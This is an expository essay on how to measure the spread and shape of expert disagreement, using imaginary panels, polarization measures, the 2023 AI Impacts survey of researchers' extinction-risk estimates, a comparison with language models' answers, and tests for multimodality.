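# Measuring the size and structure of disagreement among experts

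## What the variance of expert answers leaves out

Experts disagree when they give different answers to the same question. Economists forecast next year's inflation, doctors rate whether an operation suits a patient, and AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction, where most answers are near zero and a few are very high. A common summary of such answers gives their average and one number for how far they lie from it, usually the variance or the standard deviation.

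The variance of expert answers measures their spread, or how far apart they lie, but gives almost no information about their structure, or the shape they make. The answers may form a single cluster, a cluster with a few outliers, or several camps (groups of experts whose answers are more like each other's than like the rest). The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the answers. Two camps may disagree about a premise that further research could settle. A lone dissenter may know something the others don't, or may have misread the question. An even scatter may only mean that nobody has much evidence.

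Disagreement also differs from uncertainty, which is the doubt within one person's forecast. Ten experts who all put the chance of an event at 50% agree completely and are as unsure as they could be. If five of them instead answer 0% and five answer 100%, the average is still 50%, but none of them has any doubt and they disagree as much as possible.

### Three panels with the same mean and variance

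The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. A quantile is the answer below which a given share of the answers fall. The median is the 50% quantile, with half the answers below it and half above. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, and the middle half of the answers lies between them. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the answers.

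A mode, or peak, is a value around which answers are denser than on either side, and a distribution with two peaks is bimodal. A distribution is skewed when most answers lie near one end and a long tail extends towards the other. The usual coefficient of skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the tail extends towards high values.

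Three imaginary panels have ten experts each, and every expert estimates the probability of the same event. In the split panel, five experts answer 10% and five answer 30%. In the dissenter panel, nine answer 16.7% and one answers 50%. In the even panel, the answers rise from 4.3% to 35.7% in steps of about 3.5 percentage points.

| | Split panel | Dissenter panel | Even panel |
|---|---|---|---|
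| Mean | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Median | 20% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 25% and 75% quantiles | 10% and 30% | 16.7% and 16.7% | 11.3% and 28.7% |
| Skewness | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Peaks | two | two, one of them a single person | none |

The two panels have the same standard deviation for different reasons. In the split panel, everyone is 10 points from the mean, so every squared distance is 100 and the variance is 100. In the dissenter panel, the nine who agree are each only 3.3 points below the mean, and their squared distances add up to about 100. The dissenter is 30 points above the mean, which adds 900. The total of 1,000, divided by ten, again gives a variance of 100, but the dissenter accounts for nine tenths of it.

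No other single row of the table reliably separates all three panels. Skewness distinguishes the dissenter panel but is zero for the other two. The interquartile range is zero for the dissenter panel, because the middle half of that panel is unanimous, but it is 20 points for the split panel and 17 for the even one, which is too small a difference to reliably tell two camps from an even scatter. A longer list of quantiles separates these two better. In the split panel, every quantile up to the 40% one is 10%, and every quantile from the 60% one upwards is 30%, while in the even panel they rise steadily. The split panel's median can also mislead, because by convention it is halfway between the two middle answers, at 20%, which nobody gave.

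### Percentage points and ratios

So far the distances have been in percentage points, which can be the wrong scale for small probabilities. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that the relative frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude. On a chart marked in percentage points, nearly all of them would appear to be at zero.

The log-odds scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. The odds are p/(1−p), the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 10, a probability of 0.1% lies at −3.0, 1% at −2.0, 10% at −0.95 and 50% at 0. The steps from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% are therefore about equally long, although the second is ten times the first in percentage points. People's sense of probability is somewhat similar. *The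 role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number sense and probability judgments, reports that people find the gap between 0.99 and 1 larger than the gap between 0.50 and 0.51. *Dissecting Bayes* describes a model of how people misjudge probabilities that is linear in log-odds.

Whether to measure disagreement in percentage points or ratios depends on the decision. Suppose a flood would cost a town $100 million. Experts who put its probability at 10% and 30% differ by $20 million in expected loss, while experts at 0.001% and 0.1% differ by only $99,000. Percentage points are the right measure of how much money is at stake in the disagreement. But suppose the town can buy complete protection for $50,000. Protection is worth buying at both 10% and 30%, so that disagreement does not affect the decision. The other disagreement does, because the expected loss is $1,000 at 0.001% and $100,000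 at 0.1%, and protection is worth buying only at the higher probability. The two estimates are close in percentage points, but they differ by a factor of 100, and the price of protection falls between the expected losses they imply.

The difference between two people's log-odds also measures how much evidence it would take to move one to the other's probability. In Bayesian reasoning, a new observation multiplies the odds of an event by a factor equal to how many times more likely the observation is if the event will happen than if it won't. Moving someone from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence with a factor of about 10, while moving them from 45% to 55% takes a factor of only about 1.5.

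The choice of scale can change which panel looks most divided. The three panels have the same standard deviation in percentage points, but in base-10 log-odds it is 0.33 for the even panel, 0.29 for the split panel and 0.21 for the dissenter panel. The log-odds scale also can't represent answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which would be infinitely far out. An analyst must drop these answers or replace them with nearby values, such as 0.01% for 0%. If the data contain many zeros, the replacement can largely determine the result.

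### Variance within groups and between them

Often the experts come with labels, such as their profession, or an analyst has sorted them into camps. The law of total variance then divides the disagreement exactly in two:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group means

The within-group and between-group terms both weight each group by its size. Suppose two engineers answer 5% and 15%, and two historians answer 20% and 40%. The engineers' mean is 10% and their variance is 25; the historians' mean is 30% and their variance is 100. The average variance within the groups is therefore 62.5. Each group mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between groups is 100. The two terms add up to 162.5, the variance of all four answers. About 62% of the disagreement is between the professions, and the rest would remain even if the engineers and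 historians had the same mean.

When each expert gives a probability distribution instead of a single number, the law of total variance separates disagreement from uncertainty. The variance of the experts' averaged distribution is the average of their individual variances, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which measures disagreement. If one economist expects inflation of 1% and another 3%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the average of their two distributions has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Two economists who both expect 2%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.12 percentage points, produce the same variance with no disagreement.

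For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance at probability p is p(1−p). In all three panels, the total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, of which 0.01 comes from disagreement among the experts and 0.15 from the experts' individual uncertainty. Even when a panel looks badly divided, most of its collective uncertainty may come from what each member admits not knowing.

The total variance is not always a good guide to how uncertain an outsider should be, even though the split is exact. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2019) studies the weighted average of experts' distributions, called the linear pool. If the experts state their own uncertainty correctly on average, the pool's variance is too large, and the disagreement term increases the excess. An alternative that leaves out disagreement gave better forecasts, sometimes much better,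 in the paper's simulations and in several applications to real data.

Political scientists have used the law of total variance to measure how far a population is divided into camps. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, divides the variance between groups by the total variance, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Mehlhaff simulated pairs of groups, varying the distance between them and the spread within each. When two nearby groups tightened around their own means, the total variance fell from 8.3 to 4.3, which on its own would suggest that the population was converging, but the between-group share rose from 0.50 to 0.94. The distance between the group means hardly changed, so it did not reflect the tightening.

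The share is better than the variance for this purpose, but it has limits. It equals 1 for the split panel and also for the dissenter panel, if the dissenter counts as a group of one. Mehlhaff reports that the measure can be sensitive to outliers and to large differences in group size. Splitting the even panel in half at 20% still gives a share of 0.76, although the panel has no camps. Any split by answer separates the two halves' means, so a high share is better evidence of camps when the group labels come from something other than the answers. Because the share is a ratio, it would also be 1 for two unanimous groups at 10% and 11%.

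### The senses of "polarized"

Much of the work on the shape of disagreement comes from research on political polarization, where "polarization" has no settled meaning. Mehlhaff found 322 articles on polarization in eight political science journals since 2000, with at least 20 different ways of measuring it. Differences between group means appeared in 57% of the articles and variance in 14%. *SimPol* (Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of political beliefs in 23 European countries, measures the polarization of a single belief by its variance. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) instead treats a distribution as polarized when it has several peaks. The three panels are equally polarized by the first definition, but the even panel is not polarized at all by the second.

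In *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016) separated nine senses of "polarization" and gave a formula for each. The table applies simple versions of these formulas to the three panels. Bramson and colleagues use "spread" to mean the range from the lowest answer to the highest.

| Sense | Measure | Split panel | Dissenter panel | Even panel |
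|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | highest answer minus lowest | 20 points | 33.3 points | 31.3 points |
| Dispersion | average distance from the mean | 10 points | 6 points | 8.7 points |
| Coverage | number of different answers | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Regionalization | empty stretches between answers, in 5-point bins | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fragmentation | number of groups | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Distinctness | how little the groups overlap | no overlap | no overlap | – |
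| Divergence | distance between group means | 20 points | 33.3 points | – |
| Consensus | average distance from one's own group's mean | 0 | 0 | – |
| Size parity | evenness of group sizes, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.47 | – |

Quantiles suit the first row better than the range does, since a single outlier can set the range. Variance measures dispersion. Tests for more than one peak help assess fragmentation and distinctness, and clustering finds groups when no labels are supplied. The law of total variance combines divergence with consensus, which is close to what the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray meant by polarization. In their account, as *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) explains, polarization rises with both similarity within groups and difference between them. Size parity can be measured with entropy, which reflects how evenly people or probability are divided among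 the possibilities. A cruder measure is the ratio that Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, call balance: the headcount on the smaller side divided by the headcount on the larger. It is 1 for the split panel and one ninth for the dissenter panel.

Bramson and colleagues constructed examples showing that any two of the nine senses can move in opposite directions. This also happens in real data. On a seven-point question about whether women should have an equal role in running business and government, where 1 stood for fully equal roles, Americans' mean answer fell from 3.92 in 1972 to 1.98 in 2008. Many of the measures hardly changed, but size parity fell from 0.96 to 0.67 because three substantial clusters of answers had given way to one tall spike at the egalitarian end. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) simulates people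 who repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. The standard deviation of opinions always shrinks towards zero, while a measure based on how far people agree with their contacts can rise.

Even the direction of the link between coverage and polarization is open to dispute. In the 2016 paper, a population that covers more of the possible answers is more polarized, because variety works against convergence. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) treated less coverage as more polarized, because they took polarized factions to hold narrow, tightly packed views. Both readings make sense, so a score for "polarization" can't be interpreted without the formula behind it. Bimodality, which Bramson and colleagues think is probably the most common measure in the political literature, blends several of the nine senses at once.

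It is easy to misjudge the structure of a disagreement by counting groups. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation*, point out that a population may fall into many clusters while 85% of its members are in one of them, which is nearer to consensus than to division. A small shift in opinion can also change the count. When Bramson and colleagues counted peaks in how Americans placed themselves between liberal and conservative, the number of groups went from one to two in 1996 because the share who called themselves conservative had risen from 16.3% to 18.4%, overtaking the 16.7% who called themselves slightly conservative.

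## AI researchers on the chance of extinction: the 2023 survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire in which AI researchers forecast when AI will reach various milestones and how good or bad its effects will be. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still forthcoming in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2023 answers on human extinction are so skewed that the mean, the median and the share of worried researchers give quite different impressions.

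For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with a working email address. Respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

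Wording can sway answers to hard questions, so AI Impacts wrote several versions of some questions and assigned them to respondents at random. A large difference between the groups' answers is therefore probably due to the wording rather than to differences between the people in each group.

Nearly everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. For the outcome question, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

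- The general question asked for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this.
- The loss-of-control question asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it.
- The 100-year question was the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Share giving 10% or more |
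|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 41% |
| Outcome ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |

The standard deviations come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), a preprint with the same title as the published paper.

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 points higher. If the wording had no effect, two random samples of these sizes would differ by that much less than 1% of the time. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The answers to the outcome question are similarly odd.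 That question covers a broader range of disasters and assumes that very capable machines will arrive, which should push the probability up, but the mean answer was only 9%. Respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, and may have left fewer for the last one.

### Three summaries of the same answers

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The 25% quantile must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, and the interquartile range was 19 points, so the 75% quantile must lie between 19% and 24%. Half of the researchers therefore answered 5% or less, a quarter answered about 20% or more, and one in twenty answered 70% or more. The mean of 16% and standard deviation of 23 points describe such lopsided data poorly, since one standard deviation below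 the mean would be −7%, which is not a possible answer.

The median of 5% is the middle researcher's answer, and it doesn't measure how far the other answers are from it. If everyone who answered above 5% had answered 100%, the median would still be 5%.

The mean of 16% is the linear pool of the researchers' forecasts, which gives each forecast equal weight. If equal weights are reasonable, it is the probability to multiply by the size of a loss to get the expected loss. The mean depends heavily on a minority of respondents. The lower half contribute at most 2.5 of the 16.2 percentage points, because none of them answered more than 5%, while the highest twentieth contribute at least 3.5.

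The mean also barely changes when the small answers get even smaller. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of two forecasts of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. Averaging on the log-odds scale instead gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. But that method fails on the ESPAI data, because some researchers answered exactly 0%, and a single such answer makes the average zero.

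The share of respondents above a threshold measures how common a level of concern is. On the general question, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%, which is good evidence that the concern is not confined to a fringe. This share gives little information about how high their estimates were, since 10% and 90% count the same. The often quoted range of "between 38% and 51%" covers answers to differently worded questions, from the outcome question to the loss-of-control question, and is not a margin of error.

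The law of total variance also shows how divided the researchers are. For the general question, the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136. The researchers' disagreement contributes 0.23², or 0.053, which is 39% of the total, and doubt within individual forecasts contributes the rest. In the three imaginary panels with a mean of 20%, disagreement accounted for only about 6% of the total variance.

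Journalists mostly reported the median. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording makes the median sound like an estimate the researchers share, and it leaves out the other outcome the question covered, severe and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments.

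Another mistake is to read the 5% as a share of researchers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), which discusses the 2022 survey, explicitly warns that a median of 5% does not mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Nearly half of them put its probability at 10% or more.

The survey can also be quoted selectively. A campaigner can accurately say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI, and an opponent can just as accurately say that the typical researcher sees a 95% chance that catastrophe won't happen.

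### Heaping

People who estimate probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The ESPAI data contain clear traces of the resulting pile-up of answers, called heaping. All four medians are exactly 5% or 10%, and AI Impacts notes that the 45% quantile of the three extinction questions combined is also 5%. At least one answer in twenty must therefore have been exactly 5%.

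When many people give the same few answers, the median can stay the same as some of them change their answers, then jump when a few more do. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 38 answer below 5%, 13 answer 5%, 16 answer 10% and 33 answer more than 10%. The 50th and 51st answers from the bottom are both 5%, so the median is 5%. If two people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the two middle answers are both 10%. The median doubles, while the mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

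The share of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10% was 47% on the general question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. Because that four-point rise crossed the halfway mark, the median went from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only a fifth. A reader who compared only the medians would conclude that researchers are twice as worried about losing control of AI as about AI in general.

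The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six between the two surveys, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

Heaps also make small differences in wording matter. In one passage of the published paper, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but in the abstract they write "at least a 10% chance". Only the abstract can be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10% to the loss-of-control question, its median would have been above 10%, which it was not. The two phrases can describe quite different numbers of people when answers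 heap at 10%, whereas in a smooth distribution hardly anyone would answer exactly 10%.

### Showing every answer

AI Impacts charted each respondent's answer to the 2022 outcome question instead of summarizing the answers. Each respondent has one thin column, divided into five colours according to the probabilities they gave to the five outcomes. The columns are placed side by side in order of the probability of an extremely bad outcome. Each colour's share of the total area equals the average probability of that outcome: 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad.

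The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both this chart and the same plot for 2016. But the share of respondents who gave it at least 50% grew from 3% to 9%, a change that the median doesn't reflect.

The columns also show how each person's answers fit together, which a summary of a single outcome cannot. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues plotted 800 randomly chosen respondents in order of overall optimism. Many who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. In the full sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists would exaggerate how much they differ, since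 a large part of each group takes the other's scenario seriously.

But a chart of 800 columns can't be quoted in a sentence, and its appearance depends on how the columns are sorted. The 2022 data end in a conspicuous dark block when sorted by the worst outcome, but look like a gradual slope when sorted by overall optimism. A short list of quantiles can be quoted and carries much of the same information about a single outcome. For the general question, the 5th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 0%, 5%, about 20% and 70%.

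### A narrow band around a wide range

Readers have also mistaken the precise averages from ESPAI's timing questions for agreement. For each milestone, half of the respondents were given three probabilities and supplied a year for each, and the other half were given three years and supplied a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for the full automation of labour, which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

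Averaging the probabilities made more sense than averaging the years, because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean number of years. When Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers, the median respondent expected the chance of full automation to reach 50% in 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Some respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. Three such answers among 400 would be enough to raise the mean to 750,000 years.

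The published chart shows the average curve inside a shaded 95% confidence band. The band indicates how far the average would be likely to move if AI Impacts drew another sample of the same size from the same population, not the range containing 95% of researchers' answers. On the general extinction question, the mean of 16.2% has a standard error of 23/√1,321, or 0.63 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15.0% to 17.4%. The middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%. Four times as many respondents would halve the width of the confidence interval without reducing the spread of answers.

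The number of usable forecasts for machine intelligence rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023. That increase alone would make the band about half as wide, and the 2023 band is visibly thinner. Grace and colleagues caution in the caption that the thinner band reflects the larger sample, not converging predictions.

Adamczewski replaced the confidence band with one that contains the middle half of the individual curves. A band containing 95% of them would have covered almost the whole chart. Adamczewski also merged the forecasts for machine intelligence with those for the automation of labour, treating them as two versions of much the same question, and used the median of the curves instead of the mean. On this analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of the experts range from 1% to 60%. By 2103 the median is 80%, and the middle half range from 25% to 100%.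 Adamczewski is very confident that showing the range is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is a better average than the mean.

The answers are about as scattered before curve-fitting. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

For some years, the forecasts of full automation even seem to form two groups. Adamczewski looked at each person's probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, and found a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence did not split so sharply in any year. These clusters should be treated with some caution, because the values come from fitted curves and not from answers to questions about 2080 or 2100.

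Some of the range also comes from how the questions were asked rather than from disagreement between people. Respondents given fixed years put the 50% point for machine intelligence 34 years away, and those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the gap must come mostly from the format. Merging the two groups adds this gap to the spread, and merging the questions on tasks and occupations adds another of about 70 years. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might therefore call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. The distinction matters because more evidence might settle a disagreement but would not help with an answer that depends on the question's phrasing.

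Researchers who cite the survey rarely mention any of this. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for high-level machine intelligence, and one gave both.

### Objections to the survey

Some critics doubt that the respondents represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that it attracts junior people and people who are keen to be heard. She was partly right about seniority, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But Grace and colleagues found that this hardly affected the result, as 59% of these authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared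 with 58% of all respondents. It is unknown how the ethics researchers would have answered.

A related worry is that people who already fear AI are more eager to take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that only 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given it little or very little thought, the median on the extinction questions was still 5%. (It was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot.)

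AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would move only to what is now the 45% quantile, which is also 5%, partly because answers cluster at round numbers. This is a good defence of the median, but the mean is less secure because it depends on a few very high answers. If people who answer 70% or more were twice as common among respondents as in the field, the true mean would be at least 1.4 percentage points lower. No calculation of this kind covers the 85% who never responded, since AI Impacts has demographic data on them but not their opinions.

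Other objections concern the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, and said that most of the people answering were not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the outcome question but not to the three extinction questions, which did not include the assumption and produced higher numbers. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because respondents gave a number without a reason, and two people who both answered 10% may have had different events in mind.

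The Scientific American article also reports concern about AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone, because funding for such surveys is easy to find and much of it goes to the respondents. Whatever the motives, the wording of the questions measurably affected the answers, but the results are easier to trust because AI Impacts tried several wordings and published them all.

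People who are not used to thinking about small probabilities may also write 5% when they only mean "very unlikely". In another study, which Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts finds it implausible that this explains the ESPAI results. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. The explanation would also have to account for the many answers of 10% and 50%. Researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have had more opportunity to compare it with other rare events, give somewhat higher numbers.

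These replies are persuasive for the median and the mean, but not for the low end of the distribution. AI Impacts says it would not be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. That would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean, but it could make an enormous difference on the log-odds scale, because a researcher who writes 1% might mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred million. The survey therefore can't show how far the sceptics are, in ratio terms, from each other or from everyone else.

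In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to polls that ask for predictions because they "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. Their own survey at University College London collected 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024. In an open question, they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

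The 3% is compatible with the ESPAI results. A researcher can see a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. 86% of ESPAI respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure of 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk, and a different coder might have grouped some of those answers together.

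The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures for the London survey are correct. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% finished. The fairest comparison is between completion rates, and ESPAI's is between two and three times as high.

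The ESPAI answers range from 0% to 100%, and AI Impacts has released the anonymised data, so the diversity of opinion is lost only when someone reduces the answers to one number. The criticism that prediction polls mask diversity is still partly right, because the answers don't include reasons. The London survey offers some evidence about possible reasons. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). This suggests that disagreement about extinction may depend partly on disagreement about inevitability, although a correlation can't show that this is the cause.

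### The same question put to language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general question, word for word, running each model five times and averaging its answers. The models' mean was 10.2% and their median 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0.

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
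|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Middle 90% | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Disagreement as a share of total variance | 39% | 2% |

Averaging five runs narrows the spread somewhat. Based on Kauk's figures for how much a model's answers varied between runs, single answers would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only about a quarter of that of the researchers' answers.

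The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the 241 models' answers are not independent. The models are trained on overlapping text, which probably includes reports of the ESPAI results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by alignment training. If so, that average matches neither the researchers' median nor their mean. The models' answers have also become more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released on or after that date.

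More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. That gap is still small compared with the differences between human researchers. Someone who asked several chatbots would get much the same answer from each, and could easily conclude that the experts agree.

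## Do the researchers' answers have more than one peak?

Half of the AI researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023 gave 5% or less, and one in twenty gave 70% or more. These figures could come from a single group whose answers have a long tail, or from a large sceptical group and a smaller worried one. If there were two well-separated groups, the distribution of answers would normally have two peaks.

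A published test for a second peak in these answers is hard to find, although AI Impacts has released the data. Kauk tested whether the researchers' answers were more spread out than those of language models, which doesn't show how many peaks the answers have. The calculations below suggest that the published summary figures fit either one peak or two, and that the best-known test would reject a single peak just because people answer in round numbers.

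### Smoothing and the number of peaks

The number of peaks in a set of answers depends on how much an analyst smooths the data. A common method, the kernel density estimate, replaces each answer with a bell curve and adds the curves together. The bandwidth is the standard deviation of each bell curve. With a tiny bandwidth, almost every distinct answer has its own peak. As the bandwidth grows, neighbouring peaks merge until only one is left.

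Statisticians often illustrate the problem with 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. The printers used several kinds of paper, and a stamp's value depends on how rare its thickness is, so collectors want to know how many thickness groups there are. One researcher saw two groups in a histogram, and later researchers found seven with a formal test. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), who recount these results in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, found four with their own test.

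One precaution is to compare many bandwidths. *multimode* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2018) describes a chart called a mode tree, which plots the position of every peak against the bandwidth. Peaks that persist over a wide range of bandwidths are more likely to be real, but the reader still has to judge how wide the range must be.

### The dip test

The dip test needs no bandwidth because it uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. This curve is steepest where answers are densest. With one peak, the curve steepens up to the peak and flattens after it, forming an S-shape. A second peak makes the curve steepen again.

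Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far the observed curve is from the nearest curve with one peak:

dip = the smallest possible value, over all single-peaked curves G, of the largest vertical gap between G and the observed curve

To get a p-value, an analyst draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, and calculates the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the observed one.

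In the split panel described at the start, five experts answer 10% and five answer 30%, so the cumulative curve jumps by 0.5 at each value. A single-peaked curve can jump only at its peak. If its peak is at 10%, the closest it can come to the panel's curve at 30% is to pass through the middle of the jump, 0.25 from either end. The dip is therefore 0.25, the largest possible value. In the dissenter panel, the peak can be at the answer nine experts share, which leaves only the dissenter's jump of 0.1 and gives a dip of 0.05. The evenly scattered panel also has a dip of 0.05, the smallest possible with ten answers.

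The dip test is conservative because it uses the uniform distribution as its standard of comparison, and in large samples this is the single-peaked distribution hardest to distinguish from one with several peaks. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 from ten single-peaked distributions. At the 10% level, the test should have wrongly rejected a single peak in about 10% of samples, but it did so in at most 0.2%. The test was also conservative in *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*, which covers 22,283 genes measured in 200 samples. At the 5% level, the dip test found more than one peak for 8 genes, while another index flagged 1,596.

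The test often misses peaks that are small or close together. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) applied it to simulated data with two nearby peaks and got a p-value of 0.31, which is not close to significant. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that experts form a single group. A significant result is much stronger evidence of more than one peak, provided the answers are not rounded.

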